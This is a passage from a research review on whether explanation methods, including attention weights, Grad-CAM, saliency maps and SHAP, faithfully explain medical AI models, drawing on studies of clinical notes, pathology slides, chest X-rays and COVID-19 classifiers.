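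Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. In one, the model had to determine whether a summary carried the billing code for diabetes. In the other, it had to tell chronic from acute anemia. The summaries averaged about 2,000 words.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention's ranking of the words with rankings based on gradients and on how far the output moved when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with the gradients averaged between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two hospital tasks. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. This suggests that mixing information across words causes much of the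 disagreement, and lends some indirect support to RETAIN's design.

They then changed only the trained network's attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In most of the tasks, they often found that very different weights gave nearly the same prediction.

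Diabetes was an exception. When the model judged a patient to be diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the model loses that evidence when weight moves away from them.

For patients without diabetes, the weights were easy to change without altering the prediction, but this is weak evidence against attention. A summary with no sign of diabetes has no relevant words to weight heavily, so almost any weighting will give the same negative answer. The results for positive cases are more informative, and on this task they favoured attention.

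Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on more medical problems. They predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 acute conditions from MIMIC notes, and complications after hip and knee surgery from a Boston hospital's records. Attention weights again agreed only modestly with gradients, with τ between 0.24 and 0.49 for the recurrent network. They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights derived from a logistic regression, without retraining the rest of the model. The AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, from 0.83 to 0.80 for death, and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions. For knee complications it rose from 0.79 to 0.81, though only 48 test patients had one.

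The same study found that attention raised a recurrent network's AUC by about ten points. But logistic regression on plain word counts did about as well as the network with attention on all five tasks. For these predictions, a hospital could have used a model with directly readable weights and lost little or no accuracy.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder conclusion from similar experiments on text classifiers. They found that attention noisily predicts how much each part of the input affects a model's output, but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

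### The reply, and what it left standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it is not the only one.

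They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. It barely changed on two news tasks, which they dropped because shuffling weights that a model doesn't need proves little.

In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied widely from seed to seed, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because it also means that charts of these weights change when the network is retrained.

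Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention came from moving the weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should improve this network's predictions too. They also trained a second network to reproduce the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
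|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original model's weights were far more useful than the rival model's for diabetes, but the two sets worked equally well for anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to a few highly indicative words in the positive summaries, which kept the rival's weights closer to the original's than on the other tasks.

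The rival networks also confirmed part of the original criticism. On both hospital tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a rival that matched the original network's F1 with substantially different attention weights. The average distance between the two sets of weights was 0.41 for diabetes and 0.48 for anemia, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. They conceded that this is a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. Their reply shows that trained weights carry information about which words matter, but not that a chart of those weights explains a particular prediction.

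### Attention maps of tissue slides

A digitised tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into thousands of patches. The hospital usually has a diagnosis for the slide but no labels for the patches. Multiple instance learning trains a model on such data by combining all the patches into one prediction, often with the same kind of weighted sum used for hospital visits. Colouring each patch by its weight gives a heat map without any further analysis.

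*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) explains why these attention maps can mislead. Benign tissue that resembles cancer may count against a cancer diagnosis, but the map highlights it just as it would a tumour. When a model chooses among several diagnoses, the map doesn't show which of them a patch supports. Because the layers after the weighted sum are non-linear, a patch with a low weight can still affect the diagnosis, and two patches with moderate weights may determine it together.

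Their remedy changes the order of two steps. A standard model adds up the weighted patches and then applies its final classifier $p$. The additive model applies the classifier to each patch and then adds up the results:

$$\text{standard: } p\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i f(x_i)\Big) \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i p\big(\alpha_i f(x_i)\big)$$

In an additive model, each patch has a positive or negative score for every diagnosis, and the scores sum to the model's output. On 2,364 slides of lung, kidney and breast cancer, Javed and colleagues found that additive models predicted about as well as standard ones or better. The additive models' maps also agreed better with regions that a pathologist had marked. That agreement shows only that the maps are plausible. A stronger argument for them is that the model computes its output from these scores, as with the curves in the pneumonia model that contained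 the asthma rule. But the scores still depend on the attention weights, and removing a patch changes those weights.

Additive scores also can't represent a sign that depends on several patches together. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) argue that this matters for harder tasks, such as predicting a gene mutation that alters both the tumour and the tissue around it. They kept the standard models but explained them with a different method, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each part contributed. For the three hospital visits, it would return 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, as shown in the last column of the table.

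Hense and colleagues gave the example of a head and neck tumour that a model wrongly classified as free of human papillomavirus (HPV). Their map showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a high density of immune cells at the border, a known but unreliable sign of HPV. The attention map showed neither the conflict nor the reason for the error. In tests on four real slide datasets, their method had the best faithfulness scores throughout, with the largest advantage when transformers predicted biomarkers. Hense and colleagues concluded that widely used explanation methods for these models regularly give misleading results.

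The way software draws an attention map can add a further error. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) describes the common practice of rescaling the weights on each slide so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Every slide then has a brightest patch, even if it contains no tumour. In the paper's examples from a breast cancer dataset, the attention maps of tumour-free slides always showed strong false hot spots. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) instead drew the maps of two models on one shared colour scale, and the maps from the standard attention model often looked almost uniform.

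### A hundred copies of the same network

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built artificial data with known answers, because nobody knows exactly which patches of a real slide should matter. Each example was a group of 250 items (random numbers, handwritten digits or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells). The network was given a label only for the whole group. In the basic task, a group was positive if it contained at least one item of a certain kind. In two harder tasks, the label depended on a combination of two kinds.

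Haab and colleagues picked the five most accurate network designs for each task and type of data, then trained each design 100 times with different seeds. They scored attention by its AUC for separating relevant items from irrelevant ones. Most networks did reasonably well, with averages between 0.59 and 0.84. But the researchers counted a design as bad if at least a tenth of its trained copies scored below 0.65. By that standard, 2 of 15 designs were bad on the basic task and 20 of 30 on the harder ones.

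Accuracy was a poor indicator of these failures. On the basic task with random numbers, every network reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the attention scores of copies of one design differed by as much as 0.74. Averaging the weights of 20 networks with different designs removed the bad explanations in seven of the nine combinations of task and data, and left 6% and 15% in the other two.

These failure rates don't apply to hospital slides, because about half the items in a group were relevant in the basic task, whereas a small metastasis may occupy only a few of a slide's thousands of patches. Haab and colleagues say their results held under other settings except in extreme cases, such as when one kind of item was very rare.

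### Medical transformers in 2025 and 2026

Transformers stack many layers of attention, so there is no single set of weights to display. Attention rollout works around this by combining the weights across layers to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the output. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared it with Grad-CAM on a network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's maps were sharper and matched the wounds better, but the paper described rollout as more faithful to the network's computation. However, rollout did poorly on a test in which software adds the highlighted pixels to an empty image or deletes them from the full one. A good map should score higher for adding than for deleting, but rollout scored 0.010 for adding and 0.018 for deleting.

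*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical models that process both images and text. It compared their chest X-ray heat maps with boxes and outlines drawn around the abnormalities, using misplaced boxes as a control. In an intervention test, it also covered each of 256 patches in turn and measured the effect on the output. All of these models failed at least one of the three tests, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. A map that fails an overlap test may still be faithful, since the model may rely on a spurious marker elsewhere in the image.

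Tests like these are still uncommon for tissue slides. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write that the validity of heat maps in this field "has barely been investigated". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that attention weights capture correlation and are sensitive to stains, scanners and hospital-specific bias. It recommends comparing the maps with regions marked by experts and checking that they stay stable across scanners and institutions, which are useful checks but not intervention tests.

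Researchers still present attention maps as explanations. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) treats attention scores as a guide to the patches most relevant to a diagnosis, and cites their overlap with pathologists' outlines as support. *SlideJev* (November 2026) presents attention maps as the tissue evidence behind a new model's decisions, but adds a useful control. In one lung cancer case, the model favoured squamous cell carcinoma without an image and switched to the correct answer, adenocarcinoma, when given the slide. This shows that the slide changed the decision, but not that the highlighted patches did. Testing that would require comparing the effect of removing those patches with the effect of removing the same number of others.

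## 2018 to 2023: heat maps tested against random networks, radiologists and retraining

Unlike attention weights, heat maps such as Grad-CAM play no part in the prediction, so a map could look sensible yet depend very little on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a quick way to test this by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes.

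### Destroying what the network has learned

Their argument starts from edge detectors, old image-processing routines that mark sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very like the heat maps from some popular methods. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of any dense patch. A doctor who believed the picture came from a pneumonia model might well find it reasonable.

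In the first test, the researcher draws a heat map for one image from the trained network, then replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and draws the map again. The researcher then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. They compared each new map with the original using measures such as the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they have no structure in common.

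The second test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels have no relationship to the images. As a medical example, they argued that if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

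Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same in the first test, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also stayed almost the same. After training on shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop map changed visibly but still assigned positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

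The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured it. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird. Its rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When they took the sign into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The image shows through because the black baseline gives dark pixels almost no credit, whatever the weights are. A map that displays only the strength of the credit can therefore look much the same for a trained network and a randomised one.

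Grad-CAM's success also depends on the measure used. By SSIM, randomizing the network changed its maps of photographs about as little as it changed those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues did not test medical images, and they described their work as a stepping stone towards better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

### Failing or passing for the wrong reason

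A good method can fail the random-weight test if the image contains only one thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a handwritten digit on a black background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because the rest of the image is empty. The two maps would then look alike.

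Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what an untrained network would highlight. They placed a digit beside a rectangle or a circle, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In a harder task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop again highlighted the relevant photograph, although the network was only about 77% accurate.

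Their evidence is example pictures, not measured scores, but it does show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. It doesn't show that Guided Backprop is better than the plain gradient, which also passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use in practice. Their objection is relevant to chest X-rays because most of them show the same organs in roughly the same places.

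A bad method can also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure random noise gets an excellent score. SSIM includes this factor, where $A$ and $B$ are matching patches of the two maps:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each patch varies, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much they vary together, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a $\sigma_{AB}$ of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero. This would count in the test as a large response to the random weights, even though the noise never depended on the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may help explain why they did so well in the test.

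Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure while the lower layers remain intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain background, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and the patch should stay dark. Strong signals also tend to remain influential. If one of two equally large groups of signals is at least five times as strong as the other, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 6% under their formula. Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. The network's scores for 1,000 kinds of object still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

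In their own comparison, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop did clearly better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which reversed their order in the random-weight test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Hense and colleagues later applied to tissue slides, also did well. Several of the researchers had helped invent that method, so they had a stake in the result. They also acknowledged that blurred images are partly implausible, but their argument about noise does not depend on the experiment. They recommend using the random-weight test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

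The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) likewise describes sensitivity to random weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a new image model changed its maps greatly, and treats this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does not support that conclusion, because noise can also pass the test.

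### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, took the random-weight test to medical images and added three others. They used 10,675 X-rays from a collection on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia. Radiologists' outlines or boxes marked the disease in each collection. The four tests asked whether a map

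- located the disease better than the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, which is one fixed picture for every patient;
- changed when all the weights were random;
- stayed similar, with an SSIM above 0.5, when they trained the same kind of network again;
- stayed similar, by the same standard, for a different kind of network.

The table lists the collections on which each method passed.

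| Method | Located disease better than the average picture | Changed with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar in another kind of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
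| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backprop | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. XRAI starts from integrated gradients and builds the map from whole regions instead of single pixels.

Every method failed at least one test on each collection. On the pneumonia images, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM failed only one test, which was to locate the disease better than the average picture, while integrated gradients failed all four.

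The random-weight results conflict with those from 2018. Arun and colleagues, who included Adebayo, found that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM now passed on both collections and that the plain gradient failed on one. A different rule for passing probably explains some of the conflict. Their threshold was the average similarity of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, and a map passed if its similarity to the original fell below that threshold once the weights were randomised. This test is harder for a noisy method, whose maps for different patients already have little in common, than for one that produces similar maps for everyone. Binder and colleagues had found that raw SSIM scores favour noise, and this rule may have the opposite bias.

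The retraining scores need to be read alongside the random-weight results, because an edge detector, which ignores the network, would score a perfect 1 for similarity after retraining. XRAI had the highest similarity after retraining, 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for SmoothGrad. But XRAI's maps also changed too little when the weights were random, so at least some of their stability must come from the X-ray and not from anything the two networks had both learned.

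Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied four such criteria to models that diagnose bone and joint problems. Again no method met all four, but integrated gradients and XRAI both passed the sensitivity test, which they had failed on both sets of chest X-rays. The finding that no method passes every test has therefore replicated better than the results for individual methods, and a method's pass on one kind of image is weak evidence that it will pass on another.

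### Maps beside radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues scored how well a heat map located the disease by treating the brightness of each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the radiologist's outline. A score of 1 would mean that every pixel inside the outline was brighter than every pixel outside it.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
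| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average picture, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

A single fixed map, used for every patient, located pneumonia better than seven of the eight heat-map methods. Integrated gradients and Guided Backprop located pneumonia no better in a trained network than in one with random weights. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients did better with random weights than with trained ones.

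Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to mark disease if the goal is to locate it. This is good advice for finding disease, but such a network cannot explain why a different one made its diagnosis. A poor location score also doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score poorly for missing the collapsed lung. Arun and colleagues mention this possibility.

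Radiologists don't agree perfectly with one another, so Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, also measured how well radiologists do the same task. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists drew a second set for comparison. The researchers tested seven methods, each on the combined output of 30 networks, and measured how much of each map's highlighted area overlapped the reference outline and how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside that outline. They counted only cases where the networks had correctly detected the finding.

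Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, its overlap was 26.6% lower than theirs on average, and its brightest pixel hit the target 29.4% less often. Its overlap was 76.2% lower than theirs for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. When only the brightest pixel counted, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

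The gaps were largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. The preprint also listed findings that occur several times in one image, but the abstract of the version published that October, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, lists only size and shape.

For medical devices such as tubes and wires, accurate detection did not ensure accurate heat maps. The networks detected devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed on one only 35.7% of the time. The networks may have relied on something correlated with devices, or they may have used the devices themselves while Grad-CAM's coarse grid missed them. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the heat map method is at fault. An intervention test, such as painting out the device and measuring the change in the score, could help.

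They also found that maps matched the outlines better when the networks were more confident, so doctors may get the worst maps in the doubtful cases where they most want an explanation. For all ten findings, maps from the best single network overlapped less with the outlines than maps from the group of 30 did, so a hospital that uses one network should expect poorer maps than the group's.

Grad-CAM did even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. The paper proposes a rival method, which could have biased the comparison, but biased scoring is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 150. Some newer results are positive. The specialised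 chest X-ray classifiers in *Attention Without Grounding* passed all of that study's tests.

Clinicians' ratings of the maps are a poor substitute for these tests, because they measure whether people find a map useful, and people can't judge that correctly if the map misrepresents the network. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave heat maps the lowest average score of the explanation types they compared, and one said that a map doesn't show whether the model is confident.

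### Changing the prediction without changing the map

The tests so far compare maps across different networks or with a radiologist's outline, so they don't show whether a network's map follows that network's own predictions. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, published online in November 2023, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested this by making tiny changes to X-rays. They reasoned that the map should change if the prediction changes substantially, and should stay the same if both the prediction and the content of the image do.

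To test the first condition, they used optimisation to search for small pixel changes that would reverse the network's prediction without changing the heat map. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps hardly changed. Across the 202 test X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, meaning that the networks now ranked the healthy patient above the sick one in almost every pair. The average similarity between the old and new maps was still at least 0.76 for all seven methods.

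For the second condition, they tried the reverse, looking for changes that would leave the prediction alone but move the highlighted area to a square in the top right corner of the image. The AUC stayed at 0.88, but the maps came to resemble the square. Their average similarity to it was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the other methods, so Grad-CAM was the hardest to manipulate but still clearly vulnerable.

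Zhang and colleagues summarise both experiments with the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map, which never exceeded 0.25 in the first experiment or 0.12 in the second. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary X-rays, because the researchers had searched for images on which the prediction and the map would not change together. The experiments do show that such images exist for every method tested, and that the prediction can change even when the map does not.

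The maps in the first experiment also have a partial defence. A heat map marks where the evidence is, and the same patch of lung can be evidence for a "yes" or a "no", so a map that stays on that patch while the prediction reverses could be right both times. This defence doesn't apply to the second experiment, where the highlighting moved to an empty corner and the prediction stayed the same.

The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype, whose internal workings they could not see. They altered images to fool three networks of their own, then gave those images to the prototype. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because a small change in the predictions should not be expected to change the maps much.

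Two readers looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and tried to pick out the altered image in each. The reader with 15 years of experience was right 44.8% of the time and the one with two years 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see, but they may have been easier to notice than these scores suggest. Guessing would be right about half the time, and 23.3% is too far below that to be chance. If the readers had to choose one image every time, the less experienced one could see a difference but was mistaking the original for the altered copy.

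### Telling two retrained networks apart

Deliberate tampering is rare, but developers retrain medical models routinely. Arun and colleagues compared the maps of retrained networks by SSIM. Watson and colleagues instead used the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell two networks' explanations apart. If that accuracy is $M_{(a,b)}$ for networks $a$ and $b$, the consistency over $\alpha$ comparisons is

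$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|$$

SHAP had a consistency of about 0.33 on chest X-rays. This is 1 minus the separability of about 0.67, which is twice the difference between the accuracy of 0.834 and the 0.5 expected from guessing. Integrated gradients scored 0.203 when only the random seed changed and 0.115 when only the order of the training images changed.

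The top left pixel alone could bring the consistency down to 0 if one network always gave it a score of 0.001 and a retrained copy always gave it 0.002. A consistency of 0.33 therefore does not mean that a third of the explanation stays the same after retraining.

The measure can also fail in the other direction, because it detects systematic differences between two sets of maps and can miss disagreements about individual patients. For example, two networks might each highlight the left lung in half the patients and the right lung in the other half, independently of each other. They would disagree about half the patients, but the consistency would be 1 because a single map would give no clue to which network produced it.

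Watson and colleagues also describe the classifier's score as its average *training* accuracy. If this means accuracy on the same explanations that the classifier learned from, the score would overstate how easily the networks can be told apart, especially with thousands of pixels to learn from. Comparing a network with itself correctly gave 0.5, but this check could not have revealed the problem because it used two identical sets of explanations, which no classifier could separate.

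The figure of 0.94 for support vector machines comes from handwritten digits, so the fair comparison is with the neural networks trained on digits, which scored between 0 and 0.22. This contrast is larger than the one in the abstract. It is expected because training a support vector machine on fixed data has essentially one best solution, so the seed and the order of the data should hardly matter, which makes the explanation repeatable but doesn't improve the model.

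Combining three chest X-ray networks raised accuracy from about 76% to 81% but barely changed the consistency of SHAP, which went from 0.333 to 0.337. Saporta and colleagues had found better maps from a group of 30 networks. This doesn't conflict with the SHAP result, because they measured whether maps match a radiologist's outline, not whether maps stay the same when the networks change.

### When both maps are right

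The best objection to all the retraining results is that the maps may have changed because the networks did. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different cues, in which case faithful maps of them should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not agree across models, although they consider some stability desirable.

Suppose $x_1$ measures haziness in the lungs and $x_2$ measures the size of the heart, and that the two always rise and fall together in the training hospital. One network learns the score $f_A = x_1$, and after retraining it learns $f_B = x_2$ instead. Both versions make identical predictions for every patient in that hospital, but a gradient map attributes the first version's score entirely to the lungs and the second's entirely to the heart. The maps would fail any test of repeatability, even though each is completely faithful to the version it explains.

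This is underspecification, and the two networks can give different scores for new patients, as the retinal networks of D'Amour and colleagues did with an unfamiliar camera. For a patient elsewhere with hazy lungs and a normal heart, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first network gives a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The difference between their maps would have been a useful warning, which a method that drew the same map for both would have hidden.

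Watson and colleagues argue that their networks really did differ. They compared the internal activity of networks trained on digits with different seeds and found that the last layers were similar but the earlier ones were not. This is good evidence because it doesn't rely on any explanation method, but it doesn't cover the chest X-ray networks. They also found little correlation between consistency and two standard measures of explanation quality, and inferred that the models must be the source of the inconsistency if the explanations are faithful. This argument is weaker because the low correlation doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

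For SHAP, a 2026 control by Caraker and colleagues supports the reply, because repeating the calculation on one fixed network caused far less instability than retraining did. But the control used tabular data, so the result may differ for image methods. XRAI's maps stayed similar with random weights, so their stability isn't evidence that two networks agree. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, so some of its instability may come from the method itself.

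Covering parts of a chest X-ray could show whether two trained networks use different regions of the image or whether their heat maps are wrong. A researcher would train two networks, cover the regions that only one map highlights, and measure how both predictions change. If the maps are faithful, covering a region that only the first map highlights should change the first network's prediction much more than the second's. If both predictions change by about the same amount, both networks rely on that region to a similar degree and at least one map is wrong. Watson and colleagues checked each explanation against its own network by altering the input, but they did not compare the effect on the retrained network.

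## 2020 to 2021: COVID-19 models and their explanations in other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, researchers built medical models faster than hospitals could collect suitable data for them. Two of the best known came with explanations meant to justify trusting them. COVID-Net detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and its developers used an explanation method to argue that it relied on signs in the lungs. A group in Wuhan predicted deaths with a rule short enough for a doctor to apply by hand. Other researchers soon tried both approaches on patients from elsewhere.

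### COVID-Net and its audit

Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, trained a network to classify chest X-rays as showing no infection, COVID-19 or another kind of pneumonia. It classified 93.3% of the test images correctly. It identified 91.0% of the COVID-19 cases, and 98.9% of its COVID-19 labels were correct.

X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the team combined five public collections. The combined dataset had 358 images from 266 patients with COVID-19, compared with 8,066 patients without pneumonia and 5,538 with other pneumonia. Every patient without pneumonia came from a single collection. The other four supplied all the COVID-19 cases, and only one of them also supplied patients with other pneumonia. A network could therefore get most of the answers right by recognising which collection an image came from. Zech and colleagues had shown in 2018 that networks exploit a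 difference in pneumonia rates between two hospitals, and here the difference between collections was nearly total.

Wang and colleagues knew that a network can reach the correct answer by using irrelevant features, so they cut off the top 8% of each image, where text often appears. They then audited COVID-Net with an explanation method called GSInquire, in which a second system, the inquisitor, probes the network with an image and records how its parts respond. From these responses, the inquisitor learns a set of changes to the network's parameters, which it projects back onto the image to mark the regions critical to the decision. In the published examples, these regions lay mainly in the lungs. The team concluded that it had been able to "validate that COVID-Net was not relying on improper information", such as symbols on the image or marks outside the body.

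That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. The audit was qualitative, and the published examples are X-rays of several COVID-19 patients, with no healthy patients for comparison. The team did not erase the marked regions or the symbols to see whether the diagnosis changed. Support for GSInquire was also limited. It had outperformed SHAP and another method, according to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, but on two new measures proposed along with it.

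*COVIDNet-CT* (2020), which describes a related network for CT scans, mentions that decisions in the developers' own initial experiments had been based on irrelevant factors. The project kept using GSInquire to guard against this. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021), which describes a later X-ray version, argues that GSInquire is easier to interpret objectively than ordinary heat maps because it identifies specific factors that measurably affect the decision.

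### Networks trained in the same way

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether COVID-19 networks of this kind had learned to recognize the disease or the source of the images. They mostly had to build the networks themselves because, as DeGrave told Physics World, researchers tended to publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model. He also said that the same directions can produce many different models because training involves chance. The team designed one network to represent those in dozens of papers, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions.

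The team trained the networks on a collection assembled the way published studies had done it, then tested them on withheld images from that collection and on a second collection that represented new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the withheld images. On the outside images, accuracy fell by half, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. Guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no test, so halving a near-perfect accuracy would leave the networks no better than guessing.

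They then trained networks on the second collection, whose images all came from one region, so there should have been fewer misleading differences between infected and uninfected patients. Those networks also did worse on outside images. Janizek described the problem as worst-case confounding, where all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. Techniques for reducing a network's reliance on a spurious marker work when the marker is loosely linked to the diagnosis but fail when the link is perfect, because nothing in the data then separates the two.

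DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and two ways of altering the X-rays to find the cues. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the tokens that mark a patient's left or right side. The Allen School also lists the patient's position among the cues.

For the first kind of alteration, the team trained generative networks to make an uninfected patient's X-ray look infected, and the reverse. The altered images usually flipped the audited networks' diagnoses. DeGrave took this to mean that the audited networks relied on the features the generative networks had changed. That holds for the changes as a whole, but a generative network changes many features at once, and some of those changes may not have affected the diagnosis.

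In the other, more specific alteration, the researchers swapped the written text between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, which showed that the networks' results depended on the text. The 2018 hospital study had no such intervention test for its metal token. The swap supports the claim about text markers much more strongly than a heat map could, but only for the networks that the team built.

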